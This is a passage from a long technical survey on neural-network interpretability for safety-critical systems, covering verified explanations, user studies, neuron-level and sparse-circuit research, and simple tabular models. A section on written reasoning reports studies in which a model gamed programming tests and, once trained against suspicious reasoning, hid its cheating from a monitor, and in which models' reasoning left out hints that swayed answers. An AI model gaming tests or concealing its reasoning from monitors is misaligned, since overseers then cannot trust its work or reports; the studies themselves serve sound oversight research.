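Methods for real networks usually make the problem easier by letting the other inputs vary only by a limited amount and by looking for a minimal set, from which no input can be removed, rather than the smallest one. The standard procedure begins with every input fixed and frees them one at a time. After each step, a verifier checks whether the decision could now change. If it could, the procedure fixes that input again. A 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit may therefore need 784 checks.

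The order in which inputs are freed affects the result. If there is an obstacle and the car is moving fast on a wet road, freeing either the speed or the road condition alone is harmless, but freeing both is not, because the car might then be slow and the road dry. A program that tests each input separately and then frees all the harmless ones together would therefore give a wrong explanation.

Explanations without such checks are often unfaithful. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) tested Anchors, a popular method that uses sampling to look for sufficient sets of inputs. The sets it found were truly sufficient for 25% of digits, 17% of traffic signs and 3% of CIFAR-10 photographs. This is a strict test, since Anchors is designed only to find sets that are usually sufficient. Anchors took about a second or less per image, while proved explanations took about 2 minutes for a digit, 20 minutes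 for a photograph and almost 3 hours for a traffic sign.

Those times already include a saving of 36% to 56% from a method that merges neurons. The merging makes a smaller network whose output ranges contain those of the original, so any set that is sufficient for the small network is sufficient for the full one. If the small network is too crude to settle a question, the method splits some of the merged neurons and tries again.

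*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees many pixels at once by using linear bounds that account for their combined effect. For one convolutional network that reads traffic signs, this took 7.4 seconds per image and left 322 pixels fixed, compared with 185 seconds and 338 pixels for an earlier method. On a fully connected network for the same task, however, the explanations grew from 313 pixels to 333.

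*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) shows how computation time and explanation size grow with the network. The table gives the averages for images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| ReLU neurons | Allowed change per pixel | Pixels in the explanation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 seconds |
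| about 25,000 | 0.25 | 255 | 10 minutes |
| about 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 74 minutes |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the allowed change differs and the last row averages only three images. The two larger networks also needed a weaker definition that allows for verifier timeouts. For the largest, the verifier found an altered image with a different label for 207 of the 457 pixels and was inconclusive for the other 250. Under the standard definition, the same network took about four hours per image, and the verifier did not confirm that any pixel was needed.

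Proof makes an explanation trustworthy but doesn't make it short. An explanation that lists 457 of 784 pixels tells a reader little, even if it is faithful. Asking a narrower question can help. In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) ask only whether changes to selected pixels could turn a decision into one named dangerous alternative, such as reading a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit.

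A more readable architecture also makes proved explanations easier to compute. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies models that give each input its own small network and add up the results. Because the inputs contribute separately, the sorting method used for the scoring rule also works here. A verifier bounds how far each input could push the total towards the opposite decision, and a search through the sorted list finds the smallest sufficient set. On breast cancer data, this set had 4 inputs on average and took 36 seconds to find. The standard procedure took over 10 minutes and returned about 16 inputs. On one set of credit data, the new method was slower than the best alternative (318 seconds against 250), but its explanation used 5.6 inputs instead of 9.5.

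The same experiments show a weakness in reading an additive model by eye. People usually inspect the curves as plots drawn from sampled points, so a narrow peak between samples can change a decision without appearing on the plot. When Bassan and colleagues replaced the proofs with 1,000 evenly spaced samples per curve, only 31% of the resulting explanations were sufficient on one credit dataset and 25% on another.

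### What people do with a simple model

None of these results shows that people make better decisions with a simpler model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) tested this in preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants. They estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that had either two or eight inputs, with its weights either shown or hidden. The versions made practically the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

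Participants who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely when that advice was good. When the model made a large mistake, such as greatly overvaluing an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see its weights were worse at correcting it than people who could not. The researchers suspected information overload, with participants too busy with the weights to notice that the apartment was odd. A follow-up experiment supported this explanation, since the disadvantage disappeared when a message drew attention to unusual features.

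These participants were online workers rather than trained operators, and no one's safety depended on their answers. An engineer with a week to review a model might benefit from seeing weights that distract someone making a quick estimate. Still, the study refutes the assumption that people will catch the errors of a model they can simulate.

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, compared interpretable and black-box models in two public-policy settings. They asked people to predict a model's output, identify its most important input, and say how well they felt they understood it. The interpretable models did no better than the black-box models. Bell and colleagues suggest that interpretable models may be harder to explain than researchers assume, and that more information about a model can confuse its users.

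The kind of complexity matters as well as the amount, so a count of rules or parameters doesn't fully measure how hard a model is to understand. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) had people work through sets of logical rules. Longer rule sets slowed them down, but introducing new intermediate concepts slowed them down more.

### Simple for a given reader and task

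The number of inputs or layers at which a model stops being understandable depends on who needs to understand it and why. A nurse who adds up a risk score at the bedside must be able to work through the whole model in a minute or two, which limits it to a handful of inputs and small whole-number weights. A specialist who reviews a model before release has more time and can examine dozens of curves separately, but needs each input to have a clinical or physical meaning. An accident investigator wants to know what produced one decision, so the model can be larger if a computer can prove which inputs were sufficient for that decision and the list is short enough to read.

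Lipton asks that any claim of interpretability state which definition it uses. For a safety-critical system, the claim also needs to name the reader, the task and the time available, so that developers can test it. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) offers a simple test format, in which people work out a formula's output and then say how it behaves as one variable changes. The score is the number of correct answers. The apartment experiments suggest adding cases where the model is wrong. If a simple model is meant to let operators catch its mistakes, developers should measure how many they catch with and without seeing inside it.

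## Can the design of a large network make its insides readable?

A network with billions of parameters is far too large to be simulatable in Lipton's sense, but it could still be decomposable if someone can put the meanings of its internal parts into words. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for those parts and study how they combine to produce an output. The work resembles reconstructing a program's source code from its compiled form. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that engineers design the training procedure but do not choose what the model learns from it.

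Researchers usually describe the inside of a network in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, for instance that a piece of text is inside quotation marks. A circuit is a group of connected features that does a particular job, such as choosing the matching closing quotation mark.

For each token, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Attention layers carry information from one token's list to another's. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers are small fully connected networks that work on one token at a time. Every layer reads the residual stream and adds its output to it.

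Reverse-engineering a transformer would be slow but straightforward if each neuron in its MLP layers represented one feature. Researchers came to doubt that neurons work this way when they found polysemantic neurons, which respond to things that seem unrelated. The most famous one, in an image classifier, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars.

### Superposition

The leading explanation for such neurons has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in tiny networks.

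Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent three concepts. Each concept can have its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two.

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Boat | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To read a concept, a later layer multiplies the two neurons' values by the numbers in that concept's row and adds up the products. A picture of a cat gives 1 for "cat" and −0.5 for each of the other two concepts, and a ReLU turns the negative numbers into zero. The three concepts therefore fit into two neurons without error, as long as only one is present at a time. A picture of a cat and a car gives about 0.5 for each, roughly half the correct value, so the packing works well only for concepts that rarely occur together.

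Neuron 1 has a non-zero value for all three concepts, so it has no clear meaning. In two dimensions, only a few directions can be almost at right angles to one another, but a space with thousands of dimensions contains a vast number of such directions.

If networks work like this, an engineer must separate the concepts before interpreting them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express a layer's values as a combination of a few features from a very long list. The engineer then interprets the second network, which only approximates the first, so the interpretation has the same weakness as any post-hoc explanation.

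### The case for reading neurons directly

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, helped find the circuit that introduced superposition to the field but now thinks the evidence was misread. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons have one understandable function.

Much of the early work relied on InceptionV1, an image classifier in which almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that other researchers had since introduced to help deep layers learn. Cammarata judged 99% to 100% of the retrained network's last-layer neurons easy to interpret. If that is right, a fixable design fault had made the original neurons hard to interpret.

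Cammarata examined the language model Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, and treated each neuron's positive and negative values as separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model.

Some of that jump comes from newer models and better tools, and some from a looser definition of a single job. Cammarata observed that neurons often start with a simple meaning and broaden it during training. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. Cammarata concedes that the 90% figure depends on the chosen thresholds, particularly for weak activations. It also depends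 on whether one counts poles or whole neurons. If 90% of poles are clean and a neuron's two poles are independent, both are clean in only 81% of neurons.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the supporting measurements from another Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied to zero at every step raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron, and another model could use a description to tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with values derived from descriptions restored 73% of the recoverable performance the model had lost with the neuron switched off.

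The 95% is less impressive than it sounds because the comparison was with random text, most of which has nothing to do with a given neuron. The 73% is a more demanding measure, and it leaves about a quarter of the neuron's recoverable effect unexplained. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons output instead of what activates them. They describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. The inputs have nothing in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other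 layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, since a neuron that never adds two unrelated concepts at once could still do different jobs at different moments.

Other evidence supports working with neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a circuit needs no more MLP neurons than sparse autoencoder features. This removes one of the main reasons for training a second network, the autoencoder.

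### Objections to the neuron findings

The pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire used. An explanation that works on ordinary text may fail on gibberish, on attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, or on a pattern the model has to learn from the prompt. This is a serious objection for safety-critical use, because accidents often begin with an unusual input, and a neuron's usual meaning is weak evidence of how it will respond to one.

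Another objection is that a small unexplained share can still be a large number of poles. A network with a million neurons has two million poles, so 2% to 4% is 40,000 to 80,000 poles that nobody understands. Engineers would need some reason to believe that nothing dangerous depends on those poles.

Readable neurons also don't guarantee that other internal quantities behave simply. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single direction that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added to its internal values at four different strengths. Adding together two directions that each worked for one task produced an unrelated task. Researchers often assume instead that a direction adds one concept, and that adding more of it makes the concept stronger. Engineers therefore cannot infer the effect of a large intervention from that of a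 small one, although Hewitt chose these directions deliberately and they don't show that a model's ordinary features behave this way.

### Setting most weights to zero

Engineers could train a network to be easier to read, instead of trying to interpret it afterwards. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with small transformers that predict Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each layer and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. With so few connections, each neuron can read and write only a few numbers, which makes it difficult to spread a concept over many neurons.

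They measured readability by the size of circuits. For each of 20 simple tasks, a pruning program searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the fewest parts that could still do the task with all other parts held at their average values. When a sparse model and an ordinary one had the same overall prediction error, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller.

One of these tasks is to close a piece of quoted text with the right mark, single or double. The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections, and a person can follow every step. One neuron in an early layer detects quotation marks, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Ten layers later, attention uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

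A circuit for closing nested lists was more useful because it exposed a fault. The model measures how deeply brackets are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. The researchers realised that a long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. When they tested this, the model made the predicted mistake, and so did ordinary transformers of similar ability. A safety engineer would hope to use a readable model in this way, to predict untested failures from an understanding of the mechanism.

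Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in both training and use, as ordinary models of equal ability. At a fixed total size, making the weights sparser improves readability but worsens predictions. Making the network wider while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both, but the researchers could not preserve readability beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a note from the same project, describes the need to train a new model as a downside they accept to get clean circuits.

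They therefore trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with translators between the two at each layer. When they changed the "quote type" signal in the sparse model and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other quotation mark. This is an early result on a very simple behaviour.

A small circuit can also misrepresent how the original model works. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment on three language tasks and again found smaller circuits in most cases. Drori then gave the pruning program a nonsense task, which was to continue a sentence with "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. The program found a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time, although the original model had no reason to contain one. For a sensible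 task on pronouns, about 10 parts were enough.

In another test, the model had to choose between "him" and "her" in sentences with two names. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, using only sentences with one male and one female name. Many of the circuits failed whenever both names had the same gender, but the full model was right on 81% of such sentences, so those circuits were readable but did not describe the model. Drori blames the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training itself works.

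Other researchers have tried to interpret individual weights, which avoids pruning. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be interpreted one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models. But the sparse models in such studies are small. The one in *Sparse Transformer* (2026), intended as a test case for interpretability tools, has five layers and was trained on simple children's stories.

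Sparse weights also make proofs about a network easier, as Xiao and colleagues found for digit classifiers. Few other design choices make a network easier both to read and to verify.

### Changing the activation function

A gentler change is to leave the weights alone and discourage a layer from using many neurons at once. Elhage, Hume and colleagues tried this in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022). Their activation function multiplies each neuron's value by its softmax value, which is large only if the neuron's value is much higher than the others. Two neurons with values 4 and 0 come out as about 3.9 and 0, but if both are 4, each comes out as 2. The function therefore weakens a concept spread over several neurons but barely changes one that occupies a single neuron.

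In blind tests, the share of neurons that people could readily interpret rose from about 35% to about 60%, with little loss of accuracy. But the models needed an extra normalisation step to perform well, and that step can restore weak signals that the activation function had suppressed. The researchers warned that the change might make some features easier to see while hiding others more deeply.

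Bilinear layers remove the activation function altogether and multiply two weighted sums instead. For example, a neuron might compute

(a + b) × (a − b) = a² − b²

The formula on the right describes everything the neuron does. With a ReLU, the weights don't mean much until a reader knows which neurons are on, and that depends on the input. With a bilinear layer, a fixed table of coefficients gives the effect of every pair of inputs. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Pearce, Dooms and colleagues used such tables to extract patterns from the weights of image classifiers and small language models, without running any data through them.

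Many current language models already multiply two weighted sums in each neuron, after passing one of them through a curved function. Removing that function would make the layer fully bilinear, which is a modest change. It would not make the network's properties easier to prove, because multiplying uncertain quantities loosens a verifier's bounds, as it does in attention. For a layer with 5,000 inputs, a table of all pairs of inputs has about 12.5 million entries for each output, so someone still has to find the few patterns that matter.

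### Mixtures of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many separate MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The model that Tigges and colleagues studied has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. This design could make the network easier to interpret, because most of the network is irrelevant to a given decision and each expert handles a narrower range of inputs.

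In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) tested whether experts are the reason neurons in mixture-of-experts models look selective. In two such models, expert neurons looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. The neurons looked almost as selective when the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering program instead. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the inputs. The group has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

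It did find that their headline figure covers only part of that model. One expert in each layer runs on every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Once that expert is included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 8%. (With all the neurons ranked together, 12% would be enough.)

Routing also complicates testing. A tiny change in the input can switch the router from one expert to another, which can make the output jump. A passed test on one input therefore gives less assurance about nearby inputs than it would in a network whose output changes smoothly.

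### The shared residual stream

Every layer of a transformer writes to the same residual stream, which makes it the most crowded part of the network. In a model with 60 layers of 20,000 neurons each and a residual stream of 5,000 numbers, all 1.2 million neurons write to those 5,000 numbers, so their outputs have to overlap.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition occurs in the residual stream, because compression is most needed there and superposition everywhere would create too much interference for the network to compute reliably. If this is right, the neurons can be readable while the connections between them remain hard to trace. A neuron in layer 3 may appear to affect one in layer 40 only because their directions overlap slightly by chance, and a reader can't tell such accidental connections from useful ones by looking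 at the weights.

The shared stream also has the advantage that a direction can keep its meaning from one layer to the next, because layers add to the stream instead of replacing it. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output had roughly the same meaning in most layers, so a reader does not have to work out that meaning again for each one. In a plain chain of layers such as ACAS Xu, every layer recodes the values completely.

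### Does size itself make a network harder to read?

In *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) found that neither larger models nor larger training sets made it easier for people to predict what activates a unit in the network. They showed people images that strongly or weakly activated a unit, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. They collected more than 130,000 answers covering 767 units in nine models. None of the newer models did better than GoogLeNet (InceptionV1).

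Cammarata's results are more favourable. Versions of the improved InceptionV1 were all broadly readable across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one had separate neurons for many kinds of car. But an expert who had studied the network for years judged this, whereas Zimmermann's participants were ordinary people with a few example images.

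To measure how many neurons matter to a language model's prediction, inneratom-ai tested 23 open models and counted the neurons each had to keep for each token so that prediction error rose by no more than 2.9%. The table shows the results for ordinary models, which have no separate experts.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
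| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed fell as models got larger, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3, but the total number of neurons grew much faster. At five seconds each, reading descriptions of 286,000 neurons for a single token would take a person about ten working weeks. Individual neurons may be no harder to understand in a larger model, but a full explanation has to cover far more of them.

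Human effort has limited this work for some time. In 2025, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reported that understanding a circuit took a few hours, even for prompts of a few dozen words. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each circuit, in much smaller models. AI agents can now write the descriptions, as they did for Tigges and colleagues, but engineers then have to decide how far to trust the agents.

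### Reasoning in words and reasoning in hidden states

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Engineers can read these steps without special tools because the design requires the model to express its progress between steps as a token from a fixed vocabulary. A choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits, whereas a hidden state of 4,096 16-bit numbers can carry up to 65,536 bits.

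Some designs pass the hidden state along directly. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, fed a model's last hidden state back in as its next input, so that it could take several steps without producing a word. Compared with written reasoning, this raised accuracy on a set of logic puzzles from about 78% to 97%, but lowered it on school mathematics from about 43% to 34%. The model was the small GPT-2, so these results are weak evidence about large systems, but gains like the one on the puzzles might lead developers to give up the written record.

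Reading a model's written reasoning has helped catch misbehaviour. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on programming tasks, such as by making tests pass without solving the problem. A second model that read its reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, while one that saw only its actions caught 60%. But when the researchers trained the model to avoid suspicious reasoning, it learned to cheat without mentioning it.

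A model's written reasoning is also incomplete when nobody has trained against it. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic slipped hints into test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Suspicious text in the reasoning is therefore good evidence of a problem, but its absence is poor evidence that there is none.

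Even a model that reasons in words does a great deal of computation inside each step. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that lists the concepts a model is close to putting into words at a given moment. The tool revealed intermediate reasoning that never appeared in the output. Such tools may recover part of what a hidden-state design conceals, but an accident investigator, who could read a written log directly, would have to rely on the tool's accuracy.

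### Full understanding or practical tools

Researchers disagree about how much of this work will improve safety. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, and would instead choose specific safety problems and judge each method by measured progress on them. Earlier that year, the team had found that sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful requests than a linear probe, a weighted sum of a layer's values with weights fitted to labelled examples.

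In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published the same month, Leo Gao of the weight-sparse project replied that circuits were becoming simpler and more faithful, and that full understanding was still worth pursuing. The nested-list fault supports this view, because the researchers found it by understanding a mechanism, without labelled examples of the failure. But Gao and colleagues admit that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

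The neuron findings are useful to both sides of the debate. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons to detect harmful text. These worked better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so a classifier is usually the better choice for a developer with good labels. Neurons were more useful for finding hidden behaviours in retrained models and for checking "unlearning", which is meant to remove hazardous knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead.

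Inspecting a model's neurons could already be part of a safety case. If a developer claims that a model no longer contains certain knowledge, the inspection can disprove the claim even when the model passes every test. Engineers can also use a probe or a neuron to monitor the model during use, and measure how often the monitor misses a problem, as they would for any other sensor. Neither method supports a claim that the model contains no other dangerous behaviour.

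A complete account of a mechanism could support a stronger claim, but only about a narrow function. Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse counterpart of a large model on one important kind of behaviour, such as deception, for use in safety cases. Small controllers may be a better place to start. ACAS Xu has 13,305 parameters, far below the size at which sparse training stopped producing readable models, although the OpenAI experiments covered only transformers that predict code.

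Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or mistaken understanding as a risk of the whole approach, and Drori's circuits show how easily it could arise. An assessor should therefore ask the developer to use the explanation to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, including some where the model ought to fail, and then run the full model to check the predictions.

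## How much accuracy does a simple model lose on tables of data?

Engineers don't need to interpret a large network if a small model does the job equally well. This is most likely with tabular data, in which each row is a case, such as a patient or an engine, and each column is a quantity with a known meaning, such as age or oil pressure. The people who designed the columns have already done much of the work of finding informative features, which a vision network has to do from raw pixels.

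### Where the idea of a trade-off came from

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) examines an influential statement of the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, Leo Breiman's 2001 "Two Cultures" paper. Breiman divided statisticians into two camps. Data modellers assume that a simple formula, often a linear one, produced the data, and they estimate its coefficients. Algorithmic modellers look for any function that predicts well, however complicated. Breiman favoured the algorithmic camp and accepted that its models were more complex, writing that "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. His own alternative, the random forest, combines the votes of many trees and is much harder to interpret.

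Critics later used an observation from the same paper against this conclusion. Breiman noticed that many different models often fit a dataset about equally well, and he called this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

In a 2016 call for proposals on explainable AI, the US defence research agency DARPA included a chart showing accuracy falling smoothly as models became easier to explain. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) pointed out that the chart was not based on data and had no units on its axes.

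### Rudin's argument

According to Rudin's 2018 paper, neural networks and boosted trees often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules when the columns are meaningful and analysts have prepared the data properly. One example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 facts about a person. On data from Broward County, Florida, a program called CORELS found three rules with error rates similar to those of COMPAS. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. They predict no arrest for everyone else.

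An interpretable model can end up more accurate because people who understand it can find mistakes in the data. Rudin worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City, using records dating back to the 1890s. When the data was left unchanged, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The larger gains came when engineers read the models' results, corrected the dataset and tried again.

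Rudin also argues that post-hoc explanations cannot make up for a model's opacity. An explanation that matched the model in every case could replace the model. One that matches in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

Complicated models also give people more chances to make mistakes when using them. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, independently of one another, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one error, compared with 3% for a form with three entries.

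Rudin (2018) concludes that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable one performs as well. She concedes that some tasks may need an opaque model, but had not come across such a task in medicine, criminal justice, energy or finance. She therefore denies that a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is inevitable, which is a weaker claim than that simple models never lose accuracy.

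Finding a good simple model can also be hard work. To build a sparse tree or rule list, a program can search for the model that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules or leaves

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it removes at least one percentage point of error. Older programs, including Breiman's CART, choose one split at a time and never reconsider it, so they might use 200 conditions when five would be enough. Newer programs find the best tree in reasonable time by skipping large groups of trees that they can prove do not contain it. Rudin's 2025 paper argues that Breiman's B grade applied to CART, and that he was wrong to extend it to decision trees in general.

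### Rashomon sets

The Rashomon argument tries to explain why accurate simple models might be common. The Rashomon set contains every model f in a class whose error is within a margin θ of the best model's:

error(f) ≤ error(best) + θ

The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of the whole class. If 1,000 of a billion possible trees are within the margin, the ratio is one in a million.

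A rough calculation shows why the ratio matters. Suppose the class includes a million simple models, each as likely to be accurate as any other model in the class. With a Rashomon ratio of one in a million, the probability that at least one simple model is within the margin is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

A ratio ten times larger raises the probability to 99.995%, while a ratio of one in a billion lowers it to 0.1%.

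Simple models are not a random sample, however, so Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr used a different argument in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022). It assumes that every complex model has a simple one within a distance δ, and that every model within δ of a particular accurate complex model is also in the Rashomon set. The simple model closest to that complex model is then in the set too. If the set contains four neighbourhoods of radius δ around complex models, and they don't overlap, it contains at least four simple models.

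The theorem therefore applies only when the Rashomon set is large enough to contain a whole neighbourhood and the simple class closely approximates the complex one. Rudin's 2025 paper argues that noise often makes the Rashomon set large. When outcomes are noisy, a flexible model tends to fit chance patterns and then does badly on new cases. Analysts respond by restricting themselves to simpler models, and a larger share of that smaller class performs about as well as the best.

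Noise also narrows the differences between models. If a proportion ρ of outcomes flips at random, a model with error rate e has a new error rate of

ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e

Suppose that without noise, a complex model is wrong 5% of the time and a simple one 10%. If noise flips 40% of outcomes, their error rates become 41% and 42%, so the gap shrinks from five percentage points to one.

The source of the noise matters for safety. If patients with identical measurements have unpredictable outcomes, the complex model is only one percentage point more accurate in use. But if clerks recorded 40% of the outcomes wrongly, the simple model is wrong about five more patients in every hundred than the complex one, and the faulty records hide most of that difference.

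### Why a simple model may still not exist

The theorem does not guarantee an accurate simple model for any particular task. An engineer usually can't measure the Rashomon set of a complex class or check that simple models approximate every model in the class. The result also depends on the margin θ. A lender might accept an error rate one percentage point above the best, but a safety engineer may need a much smaller margin, which shrinks the Rashomon set. Even if an accurate simple model exists, finding it may take too long.

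The 2025 paper acknowledges that the argument is weaker for problems with little noise. In image recognition, a picture of a chair always shows a chair, and large neural networks are far more accurate than simple models. ACAS Xu shows that data in a table can pose the same difficulty. Its inputs are meaningful and its scores contain no noise, yet none of the simple models that Julian and colleagues tried was both accurate and small.

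Rudin goes further on noisy problems, saying that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" in many of them "because they can't". Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, gave an early supporting example in his 2001 reply to Breiman. His models performed equally well with anywhere from 27 to 36 inputs, and a large additive scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman called Hoadley's case an exception, but Rudin thinks it was typical.

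### What additive models can and cannot represent

Rudin counts generalised additive models as simple, whereas Breiman was probably thinking of linear ones. An additive model computes a score such as

risk = b + f₁(age) + f₂(blood pressure) + f₃(heart rate)

where each f is a curve fitted in training. In a linear model, every curve has to be a straight line. Rudin gives the example of reoffending, where risk falls with age and then levels off. A curve can follow that pattern, but a straight line can't.

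The explainable boosting machine (EBM), one of the most accurate additive models, builds each curve from many small trees. It can also add a few pairwise terms, such as f(age, heart rate), which a reader can inspect as a coloured map.

Additive models fit poorly when three or more inputs act together. Suppose a machine fails whenever an odd number of its three valves is open. No sum of terms that each involve one or two valves can classify all eight combinations correctly, but a decision tree with eight leaves can. When an additive model does badly, engineers should therefore try other simple models before concluding that the task needs an opaque one.

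Interactions of this kind probably explain some of the larger gaps in practice. *NODE-GAM* (2021) compared additive models with an opaque neural network on six datasets of more than 500,000 rows each. The network was substantially more accurate on two of them, one from particle physics and one about the release years of songs. The survey *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) similarly describes complex models as having an advantage when the relationship is complicated, the data is spread widely across the values of each variable, and there is enough of it to fit them.

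### Comparisons before the newest models

Several comparisons support Rudin's view in the case of additive models. They often measure accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) tested nine kinds of additive model on ten datasets from fields such as healthcare, criminal justice and finance, with 500 to 250,000 rows. The best average results came from EBMs and boosted trees, which are ensembles where each new tree corrects the errors of earlier ones. Random forests did no better than the leading additive models.

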